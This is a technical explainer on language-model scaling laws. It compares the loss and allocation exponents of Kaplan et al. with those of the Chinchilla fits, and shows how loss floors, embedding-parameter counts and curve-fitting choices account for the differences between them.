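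The 0.76 exponent is much larger than the others, but it applies only to the second term. The first term sets a lower limit on each model's loss during training, so the total loss falls far more slowly than a power law with exponent 0.76 would.

The compute exponent follows from this formula and the law for the critical batch size. With a fixed compute budget, making the model 1% larger lowers the first term by about 0.076%. It also leaves enough compute for only 99% as many steps, which raises the second term by about 0.76%. These changes cancel when the second term is one tenth of the first. It is therefore best to stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach.

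Because the two terms keep this ratio at every budget, both of them shrink in proportion to the total loss. To lower the loss by a given factor, N has to grow by that factor raised to the power 1/α_N, and the number of steps by the factor raised to 1/α_S. The critical batch size grows by the factor raised to 1/α_B, where α_B is the 0.21 in its formula. Compute is proportional to the product of all three, so the powers add up:

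1/0.076 + 1/0.21 + 1/0.76 = 13.16 + 4.76 + 1.32 = 19.24

The compute exponent is the inverse of this sum, 1/19.24, or 0.052. The paper gives this value in an appendix but prints 0.054 in the main text, without explaining the difference.

The exponent fitted directly to C_min is 0.050, close to the derived value of 0.052. Over eight orders of magnitude in compute, the two exponents lead to losses that differ by less than 4%. This agreement is mainly a check on internal consistency, since both values come from the same family of training runs and use the same correction for batch size. A quarter of the sum comes from the batch term, the one that later measurements have called into question. If the critical batch size did not grow at all, the other two terms would give an exponent of 0.069.

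### How to divide a compute budget

The study's most influential result was an allocation exponent of 0.73, meaning that the best model size grows as C_min^0.73. Each term's share of the sum above gives a predicted exponent, which can be compared with the fitted values.

| What grows with compute | Exponent implied by the sum | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Batch size | 0.25 | 0.24 |
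| Steps | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The paper's own predicted exponent for parameters is 0.71, because the calculation starts from a compute exponent of 0.054. With the fitted values, ten times more compute should go into a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on 1.9 times more data. A billion-fold increase in compute would make the model 3.7 million times larger and the batch about 145 times larger, while the number of steps would less than double. The team concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

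The allocation exponent also depends on the batch correction. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* gives Kaplan et al.'s exponent as 0.88 before this correction. How the extra data is split between larger batches and more steps is also uncertain. If the critical batch size grows with the square root of the data, as Bergsma and colleagues found, batch size and the number of steps should grow at about the same rate.

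Under the fitted formulas, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Developers can therefore choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run without using much more compute to train it. The optimal size is also hard to locate, since models of quite different sizes reach nearly the same loss with the same compute.

### Pure power laws and the authors' caveats

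The separate laws for N, D and compute are all pure power laws, without a loss floor. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trends to level off eventually but saw no sign of this in their data. Their laws for compute and data begin to contradict each other far beyond their largest models, at a loss of about 1.7 per token, and they made a highly uncertain estimate that the trends would level off at or before that point. They also judged qualitatively that a power law fitted the data better than a logarithmic curve.

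Months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which describes the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, reported that the compute trend continued for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations.

Appendix C of the paper lists further caveats. The team had no solid theory behind any of the laws, so it is hard to say when to trust them. The team also had little confidence in their formula for the critical batch size at losses far outside the measured range. They had not studied small datasets thoroughly, and had not experimented with regularisation or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples), either of which might change the results. This last caveat applies most directly to the exponent for data.

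The fits also use compute values that are too low for the smallest models, because the formula C ≈ 6ND leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with context length. According to the appendix, this matters when the context is long relative to the width of the network, but a narrow network has the same problem with an ordinary context. With 1,024 tokens, the missing part would add about 5% to the estimate for a network with a width of 1,600 and about 67% for one with a width of 128.

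The remaining caveats are about tuning. The team tuned the learning rate but thought they might have neglected other settings, such as the scale of the starting parameters. For most runs, they set the learning rate with a rule of thumb that lowers it as N grows and breaks down above 10 billion parameters. They also suspected that short runs could use a higher learning rate than long ones, but did not test this. Developers who follow their advice to stop training well before convergence would need those untested settings.

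### Comparison with the 2017 language models

The exponent of 0.095 for data is higher than the 0.066 to 0.070 that Hestness and colleagues found for words, and almost the same as the roughly 0.094 they found for characters. All of these exponents describe cross-entropy falling as a pure power law in data, but the two studies differ in nearly everything else.

| | Words, 2017 | Characters, 2017 | Tokens, 2020 |
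|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for data | 0.066 to 0.070 | about 0.094 | 0.095 (one network) or 0.103 (joint fit) |
| Networks | LSTMs and RHNs | RHNs | Transformers |
| Text | Billion Word, shuffled sentences | Billion Word, shuffled sentences | WebText2, whole web pages |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 98 symbols | 50,257 tokens |
| Amount of data | under 1 million to about 310 million words | about 350,000 to 140 million characters | 22 million to 23 billion tokens |
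| Model size | best size at each amount | best size at each amount | 708 million parameters (0.095), or several sizes (0.103) |

The datasets in the two studies barely overlap in size. WebText2 has about 1.4 tokens per word and 4.3 characters per token, so the smallest subset in the 2020 study holds roughly 16 million words, or 95 million characters. The 2017 datasets reach that size only at the upper end of their ranges, from 16 million to 310 million words and from 95 million to 140 million characters. If either curve bends, the two studies could find different slopes even for identical models and text.

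The choice of unit should not matter much by itself. Counting the same text in tokens instead of words multiplies D by a constant, and if the loss per unit also changes by a constant factor, as Kaplan and colleagues assume, the exponent stays the same. But the 2017 word models used a reduced vocabulary, which removed information from the text, while the 2020 tokeniser is reversible. Many other conditions also changed, so the close match between the exponents for characters and tokens is weak evidence of a common law.

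The type of network may matter too. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on WebText2 and found that they matched Transformers on tokens early in the context but fell behind on later ones. The Billion Word dataset would hide much of the Transformers' advantage, because its sentences are shuffled and long context is of little use. But the team compared the two designs only as N grew, and did not publish a data exponent for LSTMs on WebText2, which would have helped to separate the effect of the network from that of the text.

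## How much do the exponents change when the formula includes a loss floor?

Hestness et al. (2017) and Kaplan et al. (2020) took their main exponents from pure power laws, which describe the whole loss. Most later studies add a loss floor, E, and their exponents describe only the part of the loss above it. That part shrinks by a larger percentage than the whole loss, so the exponent is larger even if the models and their losses are the same. Suppose ten times more data reduces the loss from 4.0 to 3.2. The whole loss falls by 20%, which gives an exponent of 0.097. With a floor of 2.0, the part above it falls by 40%, which gives an exponent of 0.22.

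### The translation runs of 2017

Hestness et al. (2017) fitted translation errors both with and without a constant for the loss floor, and the exponents differed. They first trained two networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every shard of the data, repeating the training with different random seeds and using the median result. Theory suggested that each network's error would fall as a power law and then level off, so they added a constant to the formula. This formula matched the measured errors to within 0.6%, with an exponent of 0.360 for the smaller network and 0.300 for the larger one. The curve of the best model at each data size, fitted without a constant, had an exponent of 0.128.

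Hestness and colleagues define the constant in these fits as the error that remains once a network has exhausted its capacity. Noise in the data, such as sentences with several good translations, limits networks of every size. But the power law continued further along the best-model curve, which switches to a larger network when a smaller one levels off, so noise alone can't explain why the smaller networks levelled off. The constant combines the limits of one network with any noise in the data. A larger network removes part of it, so it is not a floor for translation itself.

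The exponent therefore fell from 0.360 to 0.128 both because the formula no longer included a constant and because the networks now grew with the data.

### Images, video and mathematics

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss on several kinds of data. The team trained Transformers to predict images one colour value at a time, and also to predict compressed video, captioned images and the answers to generated mathematics problems. They counted non-embedding parameters, as Kaplan et al. (2020) did, but did not correct compute for batch size.

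| Data | Exponent for parameters | Floor | Exponent for compute | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 3.12 | 0.19 | 3.13 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 | 2.64 | 0.16 | 2.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 2.21 |
| Video | 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics (harder than in training) | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Language | 0.070 | none | 0.048 | none |

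The two kinds of exponent can differ greatly, as they do for the smallest images. In the fitted law, increasing the model from 100,000 to a billion parameters reduces the part of the loss above the floor from 0.18 to 0.02 per token, with an exponent of 0.24. The total loss falls only from 3.30 to 3.14, so a pure power law through those two totals would have an exponent of about 0.005.

This close to the floor, the exponent also depends heavily on the exact value of E. An 8 × 8 image consists of 192 tokens, so the billion-parameter model is still about 4 nats per image above the floor (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy computed with natural logarithms). Henighan and colleagues estimated the floor at 602 nats per image from the compute trend and 599 from the dataset-size trend. They count this agreement to within 0.5% as a check on their results, but the 3-nat difference is nearly as large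 as the model's remaining distance from the floor.

Henighan and colleagues interpret the floor as the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that would remain for a model that knew the true probabilities. The part above the floor measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation holds only if an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data and compute would learn the true probabilities. The mathematics problems do not fit it. Each has a single answer that follows from the question, so the entropy should be zero, but both fits have a positive floor, which must therefore include something other than entropy, as in the translation runs.

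A floor also applies to only one measure of loss. When the team retrained their 32 × 32 image models to classify ImageNet photographs, the classification loss kept falling as a pure power law in N, even among models whose pixel-prediction loss had almost stopped improving.

The language formula remained a pure power law, because even the results for GPT-3 did not allow a meaningful estimate of the floor. The language exponents in the table therefore describe the whole loss, while the others describe only the part above the floor. This difference in formulas is part of the reason language looks much harder to improve by scaling than images in the table.

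### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) did estimate a floor for language in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The DeepMind team trained over 400 Transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their largest models had about ten times as many parameters as those of Kaplan and colleagues. The text was a mixture of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia. No run used all the text in the collection, so the team could use the smoothed training loss to estimate the test loss. The study is often called Chinchilla, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team trained based on its results.

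Their main question was how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, and they answered it with three methods. Only the third produces exponents for the loss. It fits the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E represents the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained Transformer with only N parameters. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. For idealised cases, theory suggests that α and β are both 0.5.

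Using the Huber loss and a search from 4,500 starting points, the team found

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Both exponents are below 0.5 but three to four times as large as the 0.076 and 0.095 in Kaplan et al. (2020). For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the floor is about 1.69 and the other two terms, calculated with unrounded exponents, are about 0.16 and 0.30, for a total loss of about 2.16. The floor makes up 78% of that loss, so the total still changes slowly even when the other two terms fall rapidly.

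The formula also separates the two parts of the constant in the translation runs, the loss floor E and the model-size term A/N^α. When N is fixed and D grows, the loss approaches E + A/N^α. For a model with 70 million parameters, this limit is about 2.58, of which 0.89 comes from the model's size. Someone who trained only that model could easily mistake the whole 2.58 for a property of the text.

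The published exponents mainly describe the larger runs, because the fit in effect treated many runs with little compute as outliers. The Huber loss gave reduced weight to any gap above 0.001, or about 0.1% of the loss, and those runs missed the curve by more than that. With a higher threshold, the curve followed the small runs too closely and predicted held-out larger runs poorly.

Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in the curve of lowest loss against compute on log-log axes. Straight lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of its points had different slopes. A loss floor would produce such a bend, but they left the curvature to future work.

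### The corrected fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce these values. They did not have the losses, so they reconstructed them from a scatter plot in the original paper. Each dot's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, excluded five that had very few tokens per parameter and unexplained high losses, and repeated the fit on the other 240.

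| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α (parameters) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β (data) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

In the original fit, Hoffmann's team averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. The team confirmed this explanation. The same error made their confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

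Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused a second problem, because it inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Anyone who uses the formula for predictions needs the unrounded values, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the paper's source files.

Only the loss floor, E, and the data exponent, β, changed by a statistically significant amount, and their effects on the predicted loss largely offset each other. In the example with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the corrected floor is 0.12 higher and the corrected data term is 0.10 lower. The predicted loss rises only from 2.16 to 2.17, even though β rises from 0.28 to 0.37.

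### From two exponents to one for compute

Hoffmann and colleagues did not report an exponent for how the loss falls with compute, but it follows from α and β if N and D have their best values for every budget. The reasoning is the same as for Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent: at the best division of the budget, the benefit of a slightly larger model cancels the cost of training it on fewer tokens. Here, with C ≈ 6ND, that means

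α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio and shrink together. To halve the part of the loss above the floor, both terms must halve. Halving the first takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. Compute must grow by the product of the two, 2^(1/α + 1/β). The exponent for compute is the inverse of that sum:

1/(1/α + 1/β) = αβ/(α + β)

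With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent for compute, αβ/(α + β), is 0.154. The corrected values of α and β give 0.178. If α and β are equal, the exponent for compute is half of either one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes their approximate equality as the key empirical result of the Chinchilla studies.

Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.050 for compute corrected for batch size, about a third of 0.154. Their uncorrected exponent of 0.057 is arguably the better comparison, because Hoffmann and colleagues made no such correction, but 0.154 is still 2.7 times as large.

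### The slope of the total loss

The two numbers describe different quantities, so the next step is to convert one into the other. Suppose the part above the floor falls with compute at an exponent γ. A 1% increase in compute then lowers L − E by about γ%. As a share of the total loss, the reduction is smaller by the factor (L − E)/L. The local slope of the total loss is therefore

γ × (L − E)/L

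The table shows this slope on the curve of best allocation, for both sets of coefficients.

| Loss | Share of the loss above the floor (E = 1.69) | Local slope, original fit | Local slope, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 66% | 0.102 | 0.113 |
| 3.5 | 52% | 0.080 | 0.086 |
| 2.6 | 35% | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 2.3 | 27% | 0.041 | 0.037 |

The slope falls by half between a loss of 5.0 and a loss of 2.6, even though the exponent is constant. Near 2.6, the slope is close to the values in Kaplan et al. The two fits differ much less in slope than in exponent, because the corrected fit's higher floor offsets its larger exponent.

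The same conversion works for parameters and data. The next table gives the exponent of a pure power law through two points, with the total loss at each point calculated from the unrounded original coefficients. The calculation for N assumes unlimited data, and the one for D assumes unlimited parameters. The N and D ranges are roughly those that the two studies share. The compute range runs from the smallest to the largest of nine fixed budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues tested.

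| Input | Kaplan and colleagues | Exponent above the floor | Equivalent exponent for the total loss | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.082 | 70 million to 1.5 billion |
| Data | 0.095 or 0.103 | 0.285 | 0.072 | 5 billion to 23 billion tokens |
| Compute | 0.050 or 0.057 | 0.155 | 0.051 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP |

The large differences between the published exponents almost disappear. For data, the order is reversed, with the newer formula implying a slightly slower fall in loss than the older law. The corrected coefficients give nearly the same results (0.080, 0.073 and 0.050).

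But a floor can't explain the whole difference, because it should have made the line in Kaplan et al. curve. Their compute law covers eight orders of magnitude, and most of that range lies below the smallest budget in the table. The Chinchilla formula implies steeper slopes at those smaller budgets. Under that formula, reducing the loss from 4.0 to 3.0 should take about 40 times as much compute, which is equivalent to an exponent of 0.078. The fits in Kaplan et al. give a little over 300 times as much, or 156 times without the batch correction. So between these two losses, including the floor reduces the ratio of the exponents from three to about 1.6, or 1.4 without the correction. The remaining difference concerns small models and small budgets.

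The remaining difference is only approximate, and the close match for compute in the table is partly luck. At a loss of 4.0 the Chinchilla formula is an extrapolation, since its coefficients give a loss of about 3.0 for the smallest of the nine budgets. The two teams also used different texts and tokenisers. A tokeniser that puts more text into each token raises both the loss per token and the floor, so a loss of 3.5 in one study does not correspond to 3.5 in the other. Hoffmann and colleagues included embedding tables in their counts of parameters and compute, but Kaplan and colleagues did not. Finally, the models in the 2020 experiments read subsets of the data many times, with early stopping, while most of the text in the 2022 runs was new to the model.

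### Newer fits and a different formula

Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to two newer sets of runs in 2026. The first, a public collection called Farseer, has 404 runs of models with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The second is the team's own grid of 134 runs, with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters. They also fitted a version with an outer exponent, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

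With unlimited data, the loss above the floor now falls with an exponent of α × k, and with unlimited parameters it falls with an exponent of β × k. The exponent for compute is k × αβ/(α + β). The published coefficients give the following exponents for the same runs.

| Runs | Formula | Floor | Parameters | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | plain sum | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.127 |
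| Farseer | with outer exponent | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.072 |
| Team's own grid | plain sum | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.162 |
| Team's own grid | with outer exponent | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.105 |

Fitting the plain sum to the team's own grid almost reproduces the Chinchilla values. Fitting the other formula to the same runs gives a lower loss floor and exponents about a third smaller. On Farseer, the floor is nearly zero and the compute exponent falls to 0.072, not far above the 0.050 to 0.057 in Kaplan et al.

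The version with the outer exponent predicts better, but its floor may still be wrong. Videau and colleagues point out that none of their runs came close to levelling off. The data therefore determine the total loss, but not how it divides between a constant and a slowly falling term. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the outer exponent brought little improvement.

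The choice of runs also affects the exponent. When the team fitted the plain sum only to the runs in their own grid that used the least compute (small models with varying data, and short runs with varying model size), α rose from 0.34 to 0.52 and the floor from 1.75 to 2.16. The standard deviation of α across repeated fits was at most 0.01 in both cases. An estimate can therefore be stable for a given formula and selection of runs, yet change greatly with another selection.

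### Why short curves leave the floor uncertain

Many combinations of loss floor and exponent can fit a curve that bends only slightly. A higher floor with a larger exponent can give nearly the same losses as a lower floor with a smaller exponent across the measured range, and the two fits separate only beyond it.

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) showed this with an image classifier in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. They trained a Transformer on up to 500 million examples from a large photograph collection and measured its error on ImageNet after showing it ten labelled images per class. They fixed the exponent at several values between 0.24 and 0.40 and fitted the floor and the height of the curve for each. The curves nearly coincided over the measured range, and an exponent of 0.24 fitted those points best. But when they extended the curves to between one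 and two billion examples, 0.40 best predicted the actual results.

They conclude that researchers should judge an exponent by how well it predicts results outside the fit. They also propose an estimator for curves that have not yet settled into a power law:

(error − E) / (error at guessing − error)^a = k × input^(−exponent)

The denominator allows the curve to start flat at the level of guessing, as in the small-data region that Hestness and colleagues described. If a is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary power law with a floor. In a test on artificial data with a known floor, the ordinary formula worked only when every point lay in the power-law region, while the new one also worked when earlier points were included. The new formula extrapolated best in over 70% of the 72 image tasks.

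Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also compared formulas on learning curves from five language models with 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters. A pure power law gave small exponents. Adding a floor raised them to about one third and reduced the extrapolation error by a factor of 9 to 25. Each model had a fixed size, so the floor again includes the loss caused by the model's limited size. One third is close to the 0.300 and 0.360 of the fixed-size translation networks and to the corrected β of 0.37.

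A third formula complicates this result. It also levels off, but has the form

error = k × (1/input + c)^exponent

where the constant c sits inside the power. Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula takes this form when the number of parameters is fixed. It produced small exponents for the same five language models, and for two of them it extrapolated better than the formulas with exponents near one third. Good predictions therefore do not require a large exponent. The size of the exponent depends on where in the formula the levelling-off enters.

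The search for the best fit is another source of error. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the standard Chinchilla procedure to four published sets of runs, including the reconstruction by Besiroglu and colleagues, and found that it missed the best possible score by between 2% and 180%. Other curves with equal or better scores differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for a given loss far beyond the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula made poor predictions for larger runs, which got worse as the gap in compute widened.

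Readers can seldom check how much a published exponent depends on these choices. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described their curve-fitting method, 19 supplied analysis code, and 17 released the measured results or the trained models. Only 13 included models with more than two billion parameters, so many fits rely on runs far from any floor. Li and colleagues add that each extra constant in a formula makes the fit noisier and harder to optimise. They recommend leaving the loss out of the formula if the only aim is to find the best ratio of data to parameters, which is sensible for choosing a model size but gives no exponent for the loss.

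### Splitting cross-entropy into parts

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for why the loss of large models falls more slowly than a pure power law predicts. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, they argue that only one component of cross-entropy follows a power law, and that the others hardly change with model size and so make up most of the loss as models grow.

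Their method starts from ranks. For each token in a test text, they count how many other tokens the model considered more likely than the correct one. The count is zero if the correct token came first. They then split the loss exactly into three parts:

cross-entropy = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence

Error-entropy is the entropy of the distribution of the correct token's rank, and is low if the correct token is nearly always at or near the top. Self-alignment measures the mismatch between how often the correct token lands at each rank and the typical probability the model assigns to it at that rank, after rescaling those probabilities to add up to 1. Confidence is the logarithm of the sum of those probabilities before rescaling.

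The team calculated the three parts for 32 models from families such as Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2, on text from Wikipedia, general web pages and GitHub. Error-entropy fell roughly as a power law in N, while the other two parts showed no consistent trend. Error-entropy made up 80% to 90% of the loss in small models, and its share was smaller in larger models. On this account, a pure power law looks accurate for small models because the part that scales makes up most of their loss.

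The evidence that error-entropy follows a cleaner power law than cross-entropy is modest. Across all the models, a straight line on log-log axes explained 86% of the variation in error-entropy and 84% in cross-entropy on Wikipedia. The figures were 90% and 87% for web text, and 72% and 67% for GitHub. Within the Pythia and GPT-2 families, the line fitted cross-entropy slightly better than error-entropy on web text. The models also came from different developers, so their training data and methods varied along with their size.

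The formula for error-entropy also needs a floor. Even a model that predicted the true probabilities would not always rank the correct token first, so its error-entropy would stay above zero, and a pure power law must eventually break down.

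## Did small models and training choices distort Kaplan et al.'s exponents?

Including a loss floor removes most of the difference between Kaplan et al.'s loss exponents and those of the Chinchilla formula, but some difference remains for small models and small compute budgets. Two 2024 studies examined that range closely, both mainly to explain a separate disagreement about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data.

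### Two separate disputes

One dispute is over the allocation exponent, which describes how fast the optimal model size grows with compute. Kaplan et al. (2020) put it at 0.73 and Hoffmann et al. (2022) at about 0.50. With ten times more compute, an exponent of 0.73 means training a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times more tokens, while an exponent of 0.50 means increasing both by 3.2 times.

The gap widens with scale. At 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, the budget of the Chinchilla model, the Kaplan rule as written in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives about 810 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion tokens. If the Chinchilla formula is right, splitting compute well between parameters and tokens would match the loss of the 810-billion-parameter model with 7 to 11 times less compute, depending on which published coefficients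 are used.

The other dispute concerns how fast the loss falls with compute. Kaplan et al. found an exponent of 0.050 to 0.057 for the total loss, while the Chinchilla formula implies 0.154 to 0.178 for the part above the irreducible floor.

An error can change one of these exponents without changing the other. In the Chinchilla formula, the allocation exponent is β/(α + β) and the loss exponent is αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.10, the allocation exponent is 0.50 and the loss exponent is 0.05. If both are 0.35, the allocation exponent is still 0.50, but the loss exponent is 0.175.

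*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) draws the same distinction and gives an example from a study of distributed training. Every model in that study was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which corresponds to an allocation exponent of 0.50. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.095 in parameters, or 0.048 in compute. The compute exponent is nearly the same as that of Kaplan et al., even though the allocation is Chinchilla's.

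### Leaving out the embedding tables

Two of the model shapes that Kaplan and colleagues trained show how much it matters that they left the embedding tables out of N.

| Shape | Parameters without embeddings | Embedding tables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, width 128 | 0.39 million | 6.6 million | 7.0 million |
| 48 layers, width 1,600 | 1.47 billion | 82 million | 1.56 billion |

From the smaller model to the larger, the parameter count grows 3,750-fold without embeddings but only 224-fold with them. According to Kaplan et al.'s law, the loss falls from 4.31 to 2.31. The same drop in loss gives an exponent of 0.076 when embeddings are excluded from the count and 0.116 when they are included.

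The choice of count also changes the shape of the curve. The embedding tables grow in proportion to the network's width, while the other parameters grow roughly with its cube if depth and width increase together. In a very small network, the tables hold nearly all the parameters, so 1% more non-embedding parameters raises the total by only about 0.33%. In a large network, the two counts grow at nearly the same rate. A straight line in non-embedding parameters therefore becomes a curve in total parameters, up to three times steeper for small models than for large ones. Conversely, a curve in total parameters that is steep for small models and shallow for large ones can become straight when the tables are excluded.

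*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tests how sensitive the fitted exponents are to such changes. It refits the Chinchilla runs after adding the same constant to every model's parameter count, or subtracting it. The fitted α rose from 0.199 with about 40 million parameters subtracted to 0.481 with about 40 million added, while β showed no trend. Multiplying every count by a constant left α almost unchanged. Omitting the embedding table does not subtract a constant, because the table grows with model width, but it also lowers the exponent for N.

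Researchers disagree about whether to count embedding parameters. Kaplan and colleagues took the cleaner trend without embeddings as a sign that the embedding table could be smaller without harming performance. Pearce and Song reply that embeddings capture meaning, and see no reason to exclude them. For a scaling law in N, either count works as long as researchers say which one they use. Compute estimates, however, should include the network's output layer, because it performs operations whether or not its parameters are counted in N.

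### The slope in parameters

With ample data, the Chinchilla formula implies that the local slope of the loss in total parameters falls from about 0.17 at 10 million parameters to 0.11 at 100 million and 0.06 at one billion. At first sight, this is incompatible with the steady 0.076 that Kaplan et al. found over this range and at much smaller sizes.

Pearce and Song supply the formula needed to compare them:

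total parameters = N + ω × N^(1/3)

Here N is the number of non-embedding parameters, and ω depends on the vocabulary size, the context length and the ratio of width to depth. With Kaplan et al.'s vocabulary size and context length, and a width about 40 times the number of layers, ω is about 76,600. The table uses this value and the original Chinchilla coefficients.

| Non-embedding parameters | Total parameters | Local slope in total parameters | Local slope in non-embedding parameters |
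|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.7 million | 0.199 | 0.070 |
| 1 million | 8.7 million | 0.175 | 0.072 |
| 10 million | 27 million | 0.143 | 0.084 |
| 100 million | 136 million | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| 1 billion | 1.08 billion | 0.058 | 0.055 |

The slope falls by more than two thirds when plotted against total parameters. Against non-embedding parameters, it stays between 0.055 and 0.084 and averages 0.076 over the whole range, which is the value Kaplan et al. published. The corrected coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues give an average of 0.075.

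The bend would also have been hard to see. The Chinchilla curve stays within about 1.5% of a straight line when plotted on log-log axes against non-embedding parameters, from 100,000 to one billion. It falls about 10% below the line when plotted against total parameters. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed moved the loss by about 0.02, or roughly 1% for their best models. Their fit also left out the largest models, where the bend should have been clearest.

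Counting and range can therefore account for the steady 0.076, but the exact match is partly luck. The smallest Chinchilla models had 44 million parameters, so the first three rows of the table are extrapolations. The two studies also used different text. Kaplan et al. trained even their smallest models on about 131 billion tokens, or over 100,000 tokens per parameter for a model with a million parameters. Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula errs by several percent where N and D are most unbalanced, more than the 1.5% bend. The original Chinchilla runs did not include such extreme cases, and the formula's error on them was small.

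Above a billion parameters, counting the embedding tables makes little difference because they are a negligible share of the total. The formula's slope keeps falling, to about 0.03 at ten billion parameters.

### Simulating one study under the other's conditions

For both disputes, Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was true, rewrote it in terms of non-embedding parameters and non-embedding compute, and worked out what a team using Kaplan et al.'s model sizes would have found.

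Under the rewritten formula, the best model size no longer follows a power law. When a compute budget is divided in the best way, the loss from limited model size and the loss from limited data shrink together as the budget grows. For very small models, 1% more non-embedding parameters reduces the loss from limited model size by only a third as much as 1% more total parameters would, so the non-embedding count has to grow faster for the two losses to shrink together. With the corrected coefficients, the local allocation exponent is 0.76 for the smallest models, rises to about 0.85 near ten million non-embedding parameters, where the embedding tables make up half the network, and then falls towards 0.51.

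Pearce and Song next simulated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion. They picked the lowest loss at each compute budget and fitted power laws.

| | Chinchilla formula, total counts | Simulated under Kaplan et al.'s conditions | Kaplan et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation exponent, original coefficients | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Allocation exponent, corrected coefficients | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
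| Loss exponent, original coefficients | 0.155 | 0.066 | 0.057 |
| Loss exponent, corrected coefficients | 0.178 | 0.069 | 0.057 |

The loss exponents in the simulation fall because the pure power law has no loss floor, the models are small, and the compute count leaves out the embeddings. The missing floor matters most. The effect of the count alone is easier to see in the compute needed to lower the loss from 4.0 to 3.0. Under the original Chinchilla formula, this takes about 40 times as much compute, or about 83 times as much with Kaplan et al.'s way of counting. These figures are equivalent to exponents of 0.078 and 0.065. Kaplan et al.'s own fit, without the batch correction, gives 156 times. On a logarithmic scale, counting thus explains a little over half of the difference between 40 and 156, which the loss floor left unexplained.

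As a check, Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters on a collection of books. The same runs gave an allocation exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters, close to Hoffmann et al.'s result, and 0.74 when they excluded embedding parameters, close to Kaplan et al.'s.

The simulation matches Kaplan et al.'s allocation exponent less closely than it appears to. Their exponent of 0.73 includes a correction for batch size, but the simulation has no batch-size effect to correct, so the fairer comparison is with their uncorrected exponent of 0.88. The simulated exponent is well below that, so something besides the parameter count must have raised Kaplan et al.'s.

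### Reproducing the allocation exponent and correcting it

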